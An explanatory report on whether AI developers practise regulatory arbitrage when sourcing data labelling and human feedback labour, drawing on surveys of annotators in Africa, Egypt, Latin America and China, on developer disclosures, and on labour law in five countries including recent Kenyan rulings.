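# Regulatory arbitrage in sourcing AI training data and human feedback labour

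## What is regulatory arbitrage in AI data sourcing, and where can it happen?

Regulatory arbitrage means placing an activity in a jurisdiction because its rules, or their enforcement, cost the firm less. In artificial intelligence, the term is used about how developers source training data and the labour behind it. Developers collect text, images and recordings from people who live under many different privacy and copyright laws. They also pay workers in many countries for data work, which means collecting and labelling that material, rating models' answers, and checking models for faults. Critics say developers seek out low-protection jurisdictions, where the relevant labour, privacy or copyright law is weak or seldom enforced.

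Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, traces the term "regulatory arbitrage" to debates about offshore finance in the era of deregulation, and finds little agreement today on what it covers. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, describes it as exploiting the gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its legal treatment. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, borrows the legal scholar Victor Fleischer's example of a company that would otherwise do best to incorporate in Delaware but chooses Bermuda to save on taxes, without changing its business. Pollman also quotes a stricter test from the scholar Annelise Riles, that "all relevant differences are differences of law or regulatory practice."

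Few business decisions clearly pass that test, and writers on AI often don't apply it. In *Addressing Regulatory Arbitrage in the AI Supply Chain*, Aguilar (2026) applies the term to a photo app that misread Aguilar's face, to Kenyan contractors paid $2 an hour, and to gas turbines that the AI company xAI ran near Memphis without air permits. The contractors and the turbines raise a question of how a rule classifies something, but the photo app does not, since nobody chose one legal regime over another to produce it.

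### Weak law or low wages

The rival explanation for where data work goes is labour-cost arbitrage, which means placing work where wages are lower, whatever the rules are. Poor countries tend to have both low wages and weak enforcement, so labour-cost and regulatory arbitrage are easy to confuse. GIZ's *Fragmented Responsibility* (2026), a report for Germany's development agency, does not separate the two. It attributes "jurisdictional arbitrage" to lead firms (the AI developers or platforms that buy data work and set its terms), but also names cost reduction as the basic driver of outsourcing. Its expert interviews, consultations in three regions and review of earlier literature provide good evidence about working conditions, but only weak evidence about why firms choose a particular location.

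Suppose, for illustration, that an hour of labelling costs $15 in wages and $5 in legal compliance (payroll taxes, sick pay, safety duties) in a rich country, and $2 in wages and $0.50 in compliance in a poor one. If the poor country adopted the rich country's rules in full, the hour would cost $7 there, still far less than the $20 it costs in the rich country. A firm that looked only at price would keep the work abroad, but it might well move it to a second poor country where the hour still cost $2.50. Differences in wages can therefore explain why work leaves rich countries, and differences in law can explain which poor country it goes to. The two overlap because a minimum wage is itself a rule, so where a government sets it low or never enforces it, part of the wage gap is also a legal gap.

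Environmental economists have argued over the same question since the early 1990s, when the United States, Canada and Mexico were negotiating a free-trade agreement. The pollution haven hypothesis, as stated in *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis* (Taylor, 2004), predicts that freer trade will shift pollution-intensive production from rich countries with strict environmental rules to poor countries with lax ones. The reasoning is that a country's income affects how strict its rules are, strict rules raise the cost of polluting production, and relative costs determine which country exports pollution-intensive goods.

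Taylor distinguishes this hypothesis from the weaker "pollution haven effect", in which a country exports fewer dirty goods, or imports more, after it tightens its rules. The effect is necessary for the hypothesis but not sufficient, because other advantages may outweigh it. Economists have found the effect far more reliably than the overall pattern the hypothesis predicts. Taylor and Brian Copeland's original model produces the full pattern because they removed every other motive for trade.

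Applied to data work, the effect would be that orders fall when a country tightens its labour law. The hypothesis would be that data work as a whole concentrates where labour protection is weak, because it is weak. A map of where annotators (people who label data) live can show this concentration but not its cause, since nobody can separate out the other motives for placing work there.

### Moving the work, the data or the liability

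Pollman distinguishes jurisdictional arbitrage, which exploits differences between the laws of different places, from categorical arbitrage, which exploits differences in how the law treats two things that work alike. In data sourcing, arbitrage takes three forms.

A firm can move the activity itself. For example, after litigation in the Netherlands, the founders of the file-sharing service Kazaa sold the application to a company incorporated in Vanuatu, a Pacific state that lacked a copyright law. A developer would be doing the same if it trained a model in a country because the copyright exception there was generous, or opened a labelling office where labour inspectors rarely visit.

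Data can also move while the people it describes stay where they are. In 2018, Facebook rewrote its terms so that its US headquarters, instead of its Irish office, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users. It did so shortly before the European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect. A developer similarly separates data from people when it records faces or voices where privacy law is weak and sends the files to engineers elsewhere.

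For labour, the most important manoeuvre is to place a contractor between the lead firm and the worker, so that liability stops at the contractor. This can be done within a single country. In *Where does AI come from?*, a study of data work in France, Madagascar and Venezuela, Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) distinguish outsourcing, which takes work outside the firm, from offshoring, which takes it outside the country. One platform in their study recruits only residents of France. They argue that wherever the worker lives, the lead firm sheds responsibility for wages and supervision, but often still imposes strict standards on the work. Firms can also combine outsourcing with offshoring. GIZ recounts that when Kenyan content moderators sued Meta and its contractor Sama, the companies first contested the court's jurisdiction, and Kenya's High Court rejected the argument.

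Pollman argues that firms do not do more of this partly because they usually cannot choose a country's laws one at a time. A company that leaves a country to escape one statute may also lose investors, skilled staff or a trusted brand. Remote work makes it easier to choose laws separately. A developer can keep its engineers and shareholders in California and hire only its annotators under Kenyan or Venezuelan labour law. In Pollman's account, public anger also limits arbitrage (Uber lost its London licence in 2017 after a run of scandals), but only when the public can see the conduct, and layers of contractors make it harder to see.

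### Platforms, outsourcers and in-house teams

Two kinds of contractor dominate. A business process outsourcing company, or BPO, employs workers to do tasks for a lead firm, usually in an office with managers. A microtask platform is a website that hands small paid tasks to people it treats as self-employed. *A typology of artificial intelligence data work* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2024) refines this into six types.

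| | Self-employed workers | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Outside firm, general services | Generalist platform (Amazon Mechanical Turk, Microworkers) | Generalist BPO |
| Outside firm, AI data only | AI data platform (Appen) | AI data BPO (Sama, CloudFactory) |
| Inside the AI company | Internal platform (Microsoft's UHRS) | In-house team |

An annotator's legal rights depend on whether they work for a business process outsourcing (BPO) firm or through a platform. An annotator at a BPO is an employee, so the country's minimum wage and dismissal rules, if any, apply, but the annotator holds those rights against the BPO. Platforms take the view that their annotators have no employer. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) says most workers in poorer countries enter the industry this way, as independent "work providers" on global sites. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa in an Era of Digital Apartheid*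 (2025) describes African BPOs as serving mainly as offshore centres for North American and European companies.

Tubaro (2025) argues in *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* that scholars' early focus on false self-employment was too narrow. Working conditions are bleak even where a conventional firm supplies the labour, because outsourcing has already cut workers off from any claim on the lead firm's profits. A law that made every platform worker an employee would not give them that claim.

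Hiring a contractor does not prove that a firm is evading regulation. Muldoon and colleagues list practical reasons to use a business process outsourcing (BPO) firm: managers can supervise closely, staff can train for difficult jobs such as labelling laser scans of streets, clients can send back poor batches, and confidentiality agreements protect the data. BPOs also tend to cost more than platforms, so a lead firm that cared only about shedding legal duties would stay with platforms. Yet Tubaro and colleagues observe the market moving towards managed teams, with sites such as Appen and Clickworker increasingly offering to train and supervise workers for particular projects.

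### The inputs to a language model

The laws a developer might want to escape depend on the kind of data it is sourcing. Training begins with collected text and, for many models, images. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. Developers scrape the web, download open collections, license archives or buy datasets from other firms. Most of the people who wrote the text or appear in the images have no contract with the developer, so copyright law could apply to the copying, and privacy law to anything that identifies a person. Employment law becomes relevant only when a firm pays people to produce the data. If a worker is paid to record phrases in a regional accent, privacy law could apply as well as employment law, since a voice can identify its speaker.

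Developers also need labelled examples. The best-known case is ImageNet, the picture collection behind the 2012 breakthrough in computer vision. Tubaro and colleagues report that more than 50,000 people, recruited through Mechanical Turk, labelled its 14 million images. For a language model, annotators might mark passages as abusive or harmless so that a filter can learn the difference. Because the developer is paying for people's time, employment law becomes the most relevant law, though privacy law still matters when the material is about real people.

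Developers use written demonstrations, which are good replies that people write to prompts, to train a model to answer questions instead of merely continuing a text. Employment law applies to the writer and copyright law to the reply, and the contract has to assign the copyright to the client. This market has shrunk, and Lambert (2025) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that replies from stronger models have largely replaced human ones, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems.

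AI has replaced human labour less in preference labelling, where raters record which of two or more model answers they think is better. According to Lambert, the developer and vendor agree on detailed labelling guidelines, and the vendor then delivers weekly batches, typically for about six weeks; a smaller contract costs roughly $500,000. One human label cost a dollar or more in 2026, while a label from AI feedback, in which a model chooses answers by following written principles, cost less than a cent. Leading developers still buy human labels because they regard them as a competitive advantage. Employment law governs the raters' work, and privacy law can apply if the prompts come from real users' conversations.

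Red-teaming, the last input, is paid work that tries to make a model behave badly so that the developer can find and fix the fault. Workers have to provoke and read material that the model should never produce. This work raises few copyright or privacy issues, but health and safety duties are highly relevant. Those duties usually fall on the employer, so a self-employed tester may have nobody who owes them.

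### From a rater's choice to a model's behaviour

Preference labels matter most for the question of values, and the mechanism is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a model that can already answer questions. Raters compare pairs of its answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

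P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, exp is the exponential function, and P is the probability that a rater prefers A. If the scores are equal, P is one half. If A scores one point higher than B, P is about 73%, and if A scores two points higher, P is about 88%. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it.

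Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the model. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the model gave A a probability of 73%, the penalty is about 0.31 if the rater chose A and about 1.31 if the rater chose B. The larger penalty shifts the scores further.

The main model is then trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm changes the main model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely, usually with a constraint that keeps the model close to its starting point. The raters take no part in this stage, but their earlier choices shape how the reward model scores answers to prompts they never saw.

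The formula has no term for who the rater was. For example, raters in country X might always prefer the blunter of two answers, while raters in country Y always prefer the more polite one. If each country supplies half the labels, the best-fitting scores are equal. If X supplies nine labels in ten, the blunter answer scores about 2.2 points higher, and training pushes the model towards bluntness.

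### Two separate questions

That arithmetic shows how the location of raters could change a model, but not that it does. Whether developers favour low-protection jurisdictions is a separate question, and the arithmetic has no bearing on it.

An AI developer could source much of its annotation from countries with weak labour law without affecting its models' values. The annotators there might only draw boxes around cars, or they might follow the client's guidelines so closely that their own opinions don't affect the labels. A workforce made up entirely of well-protected Americans, meanwhile, would still influence the values a reward model learns. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) reports that lead firms reserve some of the best-paid tasks for people with a particular language or country of residence, and that North America is their first choice. If those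 tasks include preference labelling, the raters with the most influence over a model may not live in low-protection jurisdictions.

The motive also doesn't matter to the second question, which is whether the location of the work changed the model. The same raters would produce the same reward model whether a developer hired them because they were cheap or because the law did little to protect them. Contracts, prices and records of what firms did when the rules changed are needed to establish why the work went where it did. Researchers can test for an effect on the model by comparing the labels of different raters, and then the models that developers train on those labels.

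## Where are the people who label data and give feedback?

There is no world census of annotators, so researchers work out where they live from company websites, questionnaires and office visits, each of which covers a different part of the workforce. Most early research looked at Amazon Mechanical Turk, the platform that supplied ImageNet's labellers. Tubaro and colleagues cite a 2018 finding by Difallah and colleagues that three quarters of the platform's workers lived in the United States. Data work has since spread to countries including India, Brazil, Kenya, Venezuela and Madagascar, but nobody has reliably measured how much of it each country does.

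### Contractors' offices in Africa

A union of content moderators (people who screen social media posts) worked with academics and a Swiss non-profit, PersonalData.IO, to produce the broadest map of the industry in Africa, *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine et al., 2026). They started with companies where union members had worked, then collected office locations, clients and staff numbers from company websites. They identified 17 firms. Six have their headquarters in Africa, five in North America, four in Europe, and one each in the Middle East and South-East Asia. Ten currently operate in Africa, together covering 43 of the continent's 55 countries.

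The map shows that these firms have offices in 43 countries, but not how much annotation each office does, which could be a great deal or hardly any. Many of the contractors also run call centres, and union members told the researchers that a person with the job title "customer service representative" may do customer support, moderation and annotation at the same time.

The staff numbers are much less reliable. Pidoux and colleagues list Africashore with 3,047,956 employees, Teleperformance Nigeria with 410,000 and Majorel Kenya with 82,000. The first figure would make Africashore a bigger employer than Walmart, which has about 2.1 million staff. The other two look like the worldwide headcounts of the Teleperformance and Majorel groups, recorded under a single national branch. These numbers can't be used to estimate how many annotators Africa has, and they weaken the paper's conclusion that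 large multinationals dominate the industry there.

The union also circulated a questionnaire through its own network, and 81 people answered. Of the 66 who gave a location, 62 were in Kenya, and 48 of the 68 who named an employer had worked for Sama. Only 21 of the 81 had done any data labelling, and the rest had worked only as moderators. Of the 58 who answered a question about pay, 47 reported $500 a month or less, while average earnings in Kenya are about $590. (The paper's figure of 42 leaves out the five people who earned under $100.) The survey is useful evidence about Kenyan moderators, but it doesn't represent annotators across 43 countries.

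### Platform workers in Egypt and Latin America

Office locations don't show where people label data from home. *Data Work in Egypt* surveyed these workers by posting a questionnaire as a task on two microtask platforms, Microworkers and Clickworker, between May and September 2024. It received 639 complete responses. About three quarters of the respondents were men, a similar share were between 18 and 34, and 60% had a science or technical degree. They worked on platforms for an average of 12.3 hours a week and earned about $1.22 an hour. Their average monthly income of $59 was less than half the Egyptian minimum wage, largely because they worked so few hours.

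The survey's recruitment method affected its results. Respondents had used Microsoft's UHRS more than any other platform (385 people named it), but workers can only join UHRS through vendors such as Clickworker, where the researchers found nearly half their sample. The survey also covered only Egyptians, so it doesn't show what share of the world's annotators are Egyptian.

For Latin America, Mushro's *From Double to Triple Burden* (2025) surveyed 30 annotators, recruited partly by asking respondents to pass the questionnaire on. It names Venezuela, Colombia, Chile and Peru as the region's main sources of annotators, but such a small sample, recruited this way, cannot establish a ranking. Mushro is affiliated with the annotation company Sapien and relies partly on its figures to list the main centres worldwide as Venezuela, Colombia, Nigeria, Vietnam, India and the Philippines. The list omits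 China, although ARI's *AI Data Annotation Risks* (2025), a white paper from a US advocacy group, says Sapien employs labellers throughout the world, "particularly in China". Outsiders cannot easily check which account is more accurate.

### Who works for whom

Tubaro and colleagues gathered far more material. Between 2018 and 2022 they collected 908 questionnaires from workers in France, 294 in Madagascar and 2,428 across Spain and Latin America, and conducted more than 360 interviews. They also observed work at four companies in Antananarivo, Madagascar. They did most of the Malagasy research in person and the Venezuelan research online, so they warn against strict comparisons between countries. The study is most informative about which workers serve which clients.

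The French platform in the study and the Malagasy annotators both served mostly French clients, but the Malagasy annotators worked in offices and had employment contracts, partly because home internet is expensive in Madagascar. About a quarter of Madagascar's population speaks French, and local companies had sold call-centre and similar services abroad since the 1990s. In one case, French shops had installed "smart" cameras that were supposed to detect shoplifters automatically, but workers on the outskirts of Antananarivo were watching the footage.

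Venezuelans worked from home for international platforms. Venezuela had almost no history of outsourced computing, and this workforce grew after the country's currency collapsed. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that the platforms paid low rates but in hard currency, which gave Venezuelans higher and steadier incomes than local jobs did.

Some supply chains are hard to place in any one country. A French worker in the study checked whether a voice assistant had understood its users. The American lead firm used a Chinese platform, which advertised the job on a Japanese website. A Spanish subcontractor handled recruitment and an Italian one managed the daily work. An accountant could attribute the same hour of labour to any of these six countries, depending on which invoice they looked at.

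Some of this work stays in rich countries because of the language it requires. For *SQuARe* (2023), a Korean dataset of sensitive questions and acceptable answers, researchers hired 258 people through a South Korean platform, all but one of them from South Korea. Pay started at 12,000 won an hour, about 30% above the country's minimum wage. Mushro reports that a voice recording in European Spanish can pay more than three times as much as one in Latin American Spanish. Developers that need English labels have many more places to choose from, because rich and poor countries both have large numbers of fluent speakers.

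### China's inland centres

Most research on data work covers American and European companies. Wu, Muldoon and Xia (2025), in *Global data empires*, studied Chinese ones. Between July 2019 and January 2024 they visited 11 sites and interviewed 192 people, 102 of whom were annotators, team leads or supervisors. They found that Chinese developers seldom send annotation abroad. Companies on the east coast instead send it to poorer provinces such as Guizhou, Shanxi and Gansu. They call this practice "inland-sourcing".

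Much of the work happens in "data labelling bases", which each serve a single technology company. A base typically has 50 to 100 workers, who earn 1,500 yuan (about $209) a month plus bonuses for each piece of work. Local governments usually waive the rent for at least three years and cover running costs. One large company had six bases by 2021 and planned another 17. Independent "data labelling factories" are bigger, with 500 to 1,000 workers, and take orders from several companies at once. One of them employed only vocational-school students on internships. Sixth Tone's *Behind China's AI Boom Are Computer Rooms Full of Rural Workers* describes labelling in these regions as a tool for reducing poverty. Wu and colleagues argue that the Chinese government uses it to create jobs and narrow the gap between the coast and the inland provinces.

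Even with subsidies, a base often costs more than an outside contractor. Companies accept the expense because labelled data can reveal what they plan to build next, and because Chinese law strictly controls the export of data, which keeps annotation work in China.

All 11 of Wu and colleagues' sites were in China, so they were unlikely to find annotation done abroad for Chinese clients. But Tubaro and colleagues learned of small Egyptian firms that label data for clients in China and the Gulf. The owner of one data company said that workers in a Cairo suburb check images from Chinese face-recognition cameras. If ARI is right about Sapien, foreign companies also hire annotators inside China.

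The evidence for the American half of the comparison is weaker, because Wu and colleagues did no fieldwork in the United States and relied on earlier studies, many of which were designed to examine offshore work. The contrast between American offshoring and Chinese domestic sourcing is probably real, but these sources likely exaggerate it.

### What developers disclose

Developers and their vendors know whom they pay, and OpenAI published some of this information in its early papers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports a voluntary survey of 21 labellers, of whom 45% were American and 30% Filipino. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a model that searched the web to answer questions, reports that ten contractors came from the freelance site Upwork and 46 from the labelling company Surge AI. The five most active contractors provided about half the data.

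The best-known survey of these workers is in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the annotation company Scale AI, after screening them partly for agreement with its own researchers. Nineteen answered an anonymous questionnaire. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American, and 5% each Albanian, Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, Indian, Uruguayan and Zimbabwean. These percentages fit 18 answers, which would mean four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person of each other nationality.

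The questionnaire asked labellers about their ethnicity and nationality but not where they lived, though readers often mistake these figures for locations. Chalkidis (2025) writes in *Decoding Alignment* that 53% of the labellers were based in South-East Asia, but 53% is the share who described their ethnicity as Southeast Asian. Ten people chose that ethnicity although only four were Filipino, so some of the Bangladeshis probably chose it too.

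According to Chalkidis, the raters who produced Anthropic's early feedback data, also from 2022, all lived in the United States, and most were experienced Mechanical Turk workers. About 68% were White. Anthropic later published roughly 160,000 of their comparisons. Two leading developers were buying the same kind of preference label at about the same time, one from a largely non-American team and the other entirely from US residents.

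Later documents contain less detail. Chalkidis audited what the makers of six model families had published up to August 2025, and found nothing further about the raters for GPT-4 or OpenAI's later models. For Gemini, Google wrote only that it considers diversity of gender, age and ethnicity in "certain" data projects. Anthropic says in the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 that it hires workers through data work platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and test models adversarially. It requires the platforms to pay fairly and maintain safe workplaces "regardless of location". The passage contains no countries, headcounts or pay rates.

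Sometimes the buyer doesn't know where the workers are. For *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset for checking factual claims, researchers hired 25 annotators through Appen. The researchers learned that the annotators' average age was 42 and that 64% were women, but Appen did not share their locations or nationalities. *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* (Du and Okolo, 2025) criticises the whole industry for this lack of transparency.

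### What "disproportionate" requires

Four Filipinos among 18 respondents sounds like a lot for one country. To decide whether it is disproportionate, one needs to know how many to expect. Economists use a measure called the location quotient (LQ):

LQ = country's share of annotators ÷ country's share of a comparison workforce

A quotient of 1 means that a country's share of annotators equals its share of the comparison workforce, and a quotient of 2 means that its share of annotators is twice that.

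The result depends heavily on the comparison group. One option is the world's labour force, of which we can assume the Philippines has about 1.4% and the United States about 4.7%. But at least 96% of the instructions in OpenAI's dataset were in English, so a fairer comparison might be with people who can do skilled computer work in English. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of those people live in the Philippines and 25% in the United States.

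| | Philippines | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 4 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| Share of respondents | 22.2% | 16.7% |
| 95% range for that share | 6.4% to 47.6% | 3.6% to 41.4% |
| LQ, whole labour force | 16 (4.6 to 34) | 3.5 (0.8 to 8.8) |
| LQ, skilled English speakers | 4.4 (1.3 to 9.5) | 0.7 (0.1 to 1.7) |

With the first comparison, both countries have more than their share of labellers. With the second, the United States drops below 1.

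The ranges are wide because only 18 people answered. The range for the Philippines runs from 6.4%, the true share at which a sample of 18 would include four or more Filipinos only 2.5% of the time, to 47.6%, the share at which it would include four or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Even at the lower limit, the Philippines has a quotient above 1 under both comparisons, so Filipinos were probably over-represented in the pool from which OpenAI hired. The American range includes 1 under both comparisons, so the survey cannot show whether Americans were over- or under-represented.

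These calculations treat the respondents as a random sample, but they were volunteers. About 22 of the 40 contractors gave no nationality, so the Filipino share of the team could have been anywhere from 10%, if none of them were Filipino, to 65%, if all of them were. The apparent move away from American labour between OpenAI's two surveys could also be chance. The 2020 figures fit nine Americans among 20 answers, compared with three among 18 in 2022, and two samples of this size from the same pool would differ by at least that much about one time in twelve.

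Nationality is also a poor guide to residence, since a Filipino labeller may live in California. A count of people can differ greatly from a count of labels. WebGPT's five busiest contractors, 9% of the workforce, supplied half the data. If all five had lived in one country, a headcount would have badly understated that country's influence on the model.

A restriction that Tubaro and colleagues found in Venezuela is stronger evidence of concentration. One platform had temporarily limited Venezuelans to 10% of the tasks in its international projects, partly to keep its workforce diverse and partly because it considered their work poor. The researchers blamed power cuts, slow internet and old computers. The limit shut out slower workers, and some people tried to get round it with scripts, so Venezuelans evidently wanted more than 10% of the tasks. Venezuela has less than 0.5% of the world's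 population, so its quotient on that platform was above 20. Heavy concentration can also occur in rich countries. If three quarters of Mechanical Turk's workers lived in the United States in 2018, the American quotient there was about 16, measured against the whole labour force.

High quotients would suggest regulatory arbitrage only if they were more common in countries with weak labour law than in countries with stronger law but similar wages and language skills.

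### Who does the red-teaming

Developers hire two quite different groups to attack their own models. One group, crowd workers, looks for ordinary harmful behaviour in large volumes. In Anthropic's 2022 project, workers in the United States chatted with a model, tried to get harmful answers from it, and picked the more harmful answer in each pair. Anthropic still buys adversarial testing through data work platforms. According to its 2026 system card, its contracts with these platforms include "wellness standards" for crowd workers, but the card's passage on these standards does not give the testers' location, pay or employment status.

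Specialists test for rarer and more serious dangers, such as help with biological or chemical weapons. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used panels of experts from inside and outside the company and ran trials to measure how much the model could help someone develop such weapons. One trial had five teams, each with a PhD biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models. Another compared seven chemists who could use the model with three who had only the internet. Anthropic describes these people mainly by their qualifications and gives little indication of where they live.

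Pidoux and colleagues, citing an investigation by *Time*, recount that Kenyan workers at Sama read and classified disturbing content so that OpenAI could train ChatGPT's safety systems. The workers earned less than $2 an hour. Discussions of red-teaming often mention them, but their work was labelling, because they sorted existing material and did not try to make a model misbehave. The case shows that OpenAI bought distressing work in a low-wage country, but it is not evidence of where red-teamers live.

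### Expert raters in rich countries

As models improve, fewer people can judge their answers, and developers have begun paying specialists to do it. Mushro describes a shift from large volumes of simple labels towards smaller amounts of high-quality data. Platforms often reserve the more valuable tasks, such as checking a chain of reasoning, for people with formal credentials or links to a company. Lead firms also prefer North Americans for some of the best-paid tasks. These patterns suggest that a growing share of the pay for this work goes to rich countries.

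The size of that share is unclear. Oxford Economics (2025) puts the American data annotation market at between $2.7 billion and $5.0 billion in 2024. Scale AI, which sells annotation and has an interest in appearing to create American jobs, hosts the report on its website. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate of $2.56 billion for the whole world in the same year, and Tubaro cites one of $3.77 billion. Even the low American figure is higher than one of these global estimates, so the estimates must measure different things and can't be used to work out how the industry's spending divides between countries.

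Even accurate spending figures would be a poor guide to the number of workers in each country. Suppose a developer pays an American specialist $61 an hour and Egyptian platform workers $1.22 an hour, which is what they earn on average. One American hour would cost as much as 50 Egyptian hours, so if the developer split its budget equally between the two countries, Egyptians would work 98% of the hours. Rich countries could therefore receive most of the money even if most annotators live in poor ones.

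Expertise does not divide neatly between rich and poor countries either. Most of the Egyptian respondents had degrees, as did about 90% of those in the InstructGPT survey. A labelling factory in Chongqing, in south-western China, selects annotators for mathematical tasks by their marks in the national university entrance exam. Job titles can also mislead. Mushro cites an investigation in South Africa which found that advertisements for AI "tutors" and "trainers" often led to ordinary piecework.

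Many annotators in rich countries are not highly paid experts. About two thirds of the French workers Tubaro and colleagues surveyed had another job, and few did data work full-time, because the pay was too low for the French cost of living.

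## Is the work drawn by weak labour law or by low wages?

Writers on data work usually name both causes together. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) describes annotation as outsourced to countries "where wages are lower and labour regulations are less defined". Context's *Data annotation being outsourced as AI use explodes* reports that lax rules and low wages are the norm, and GIZ (2026), in *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms*, adds high youth unemployment. These are fair descriptions of the places, but they don't show which condition a lead firm responds to.

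### Labour law in five countries

A lead firm's potential gain from weak labour law depends on how much the law differs between countries. The table compares labour law as written, with Germany as the example from the European Union. The column on lead firms covers what they owe a contractor's staff.

| | Employee status | Minimum wage | Lead firm's liability | Psychological injury | Collective bargaining |
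|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal test of economic dependence; California presumes employment | $7.25 an hour federally, more in many states | Only as a joint employer | Varies by state; some require a physical injury too | Employees only |
| Germany | Depends on how far others direct the work | €13.90 an hour in 2026 | Contractors guarantee the minimum wage of subcontractors' staff; end clients usually don't | Employers must assess mental strain | Employees, and freelancers who depend mainly on one client |
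| Kenya | Requires a contract of service | Varies by occupation and area | Unsettled | General safety duty; compensation for accidents and occupational disease | Constitutional right |
| Philippines | Four-part test, chiefly of control | Varies by region | Shared liability for unpaid wages, though contracting rules leave out BPOs | Employers must have a mental-health policy | Employees; the self-employed may only form associations |
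| India | Employees, with a separate category for platform workers | State minimums above a national floor | Local principal must pay if its contractor defaults | Compensation for accidents and listed diseases | Employees; a union with 51% support negotiates alone |

In all five countries most labour rights belong to employees, so an annotator's employment status can matter as much as the country. *AI and the African Gig Economy*, from CIPIT, a law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, says that Kenyan annotators remain independent contractors, without a minimum wage or paid leave. That is true of people who work through platforms, but Sama's office staff had employment contracts.

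A platform worker in a rich country may be no better off. In 2020 Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled that a man who checked product displays for a microtask platform was its employee. He had completed 2,978 tasks in 11 months, and the platform's rating system had pushed him to work steadily under its direction. The ruling depended on his circumstances, and someone who labels images at home for three platforms could easily lose a similar case. The EU's Platform Work Directive adds a presumption of employment where a platform directs the work. India's Code on Social Security, in force since November 2025, instead requires platforms to pay 1% to 2% of turnover towards workers' welfare, but does not give platform workers the minimum wage.

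Richer countries do not always have stronger labour protections in their statutes. The Philippine Labor Code makes a company share liability when its contractor fails to pay wages, and India has a similar rule. In the United States, a company owes its contractor's staff nothing unless a court finds that it was a joint employer. Under the statutes alone, a company would be more exposed to claims for unpaid wages in Manila than in Texas.

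Governments have softened these rules for the outsourcing industry. In 2017 the Philippine labour department announced that its regulations on contracting did not apply to business process outsourcing. The Indian state of Karnataka, whose capital is Bengaluru, long exempted technology and outsourcing firms from a law on written terms of employment. Rules on shared liability also depend on a local court being able to reach the client. An annotator in Manila with a claim against a Californian developer would first have to identify the client, which a confidentiality agreement can make difficult.

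Many annotators earn more than the minimum wage, so its level matters less than one might expect. From November 2024, the legal minimum for a general labourer in Nairobi was about $125 a month, or roughly 60 cents an hour. The Sama workers who classified text for OpenAI earned less than $2 an hour, but this was two to three times the legal minimum. The Egyptians surveyed on microtask platforms earned an average of $1.22 an hour, about twice the hourly equivalent of Egypt's monthly minimum. Better enforcement of the existing minimums would not have raised average pay much in either group. Some workers do earn less than the minimum, as CIPIT reports of Kenyan gig workers. Piece rates can cause this when tasks are slow or scarce.

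Weak protection probably harms workers most when the injury is psychological. Pidoux and colleagues found both short-term contracts and psychological strain among African data workers. People who read violent or sexual material all day may fall ill months later, when their contract has already ended. They then have to prove that the work caused the illness, often against a former employer that holds the only record of what they saw. A compensation scheme that covers "occupational disease" in general terms gives them little to rely on.

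### Kenya's courts and Kenya's parliament

Kenyan law gives workers unusually strong collective rights. Article 41 of the constitution guarantees fair labour practices and the right to join a union, as Oraro & Company Advocates' *Legal Analysis of Trade Union Recognition and Collective Bargaining* (2026) explains. Workers have also had some success in court. In June 2023 the employment court held that Meta was the "principal" employer of moderators hired by Sama, according to DW's *Kenya*. The judge ruled before any trial of the facts. Foxglove, which campaigns on the moderators' behalf, calls the decision the first of its kind in the world in *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation*.

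The moderators then spent more than a year arguing about whether the case could go ahead. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal confirmed that they could sue Meta in Kenya. ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* puts their number at about 185 and their claim at $1.6 billion. But The Standard's *Loss and win for Meta and moderators* reports that the court also lifted orders that had forced Sama to keep them on during the case, after their contracts ended.

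Two rulings in 2026 strengthened the law further. On 11 June the employment court ruled in a case between a plantation workers' union, a plantation company and an outsourcing firm. *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* (Omelo and Nyarianya, 2026) reports that outsourced workers may now join unions and benefit from the collective agreement where they work. This account comes from the union federation COTU. Its leader, Francis Atwoli, told The Eastleigh Voice that some outsourced staff earn half as much as permanent colleagues in the same job (*COTU backs High Court decision allowing outsourced workers to unionise*). On 24 July the Court of Appeal ruled that county health workers on repeated short-term contracts had become permanent staff. Khusoko (2026) expects private employers to be affected too.

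Neither case involved data work, and the union ruling fits it badly. A plantation worker supplied by an agency works beside permanent staff, who may have an agreement that the agency worker could benefit from. An annotator labels text for a company in California from the contractor's own office, where there might be no such agreement unless a judge treated the client as the workplace. The ruling on repeated contracts looks more useful to annotators, because many of them work on short contracts. Oraro & Company Advocates' *Continuous Fixed-Term Contracts vis-a-vis Permanent Employment* (2026) describes the protected employees as those whose work is permanent, continuous and integral to the organisation. A BPO whose client orders labels in six-week batches could dispute that its annotators' work is permanent or continuous.

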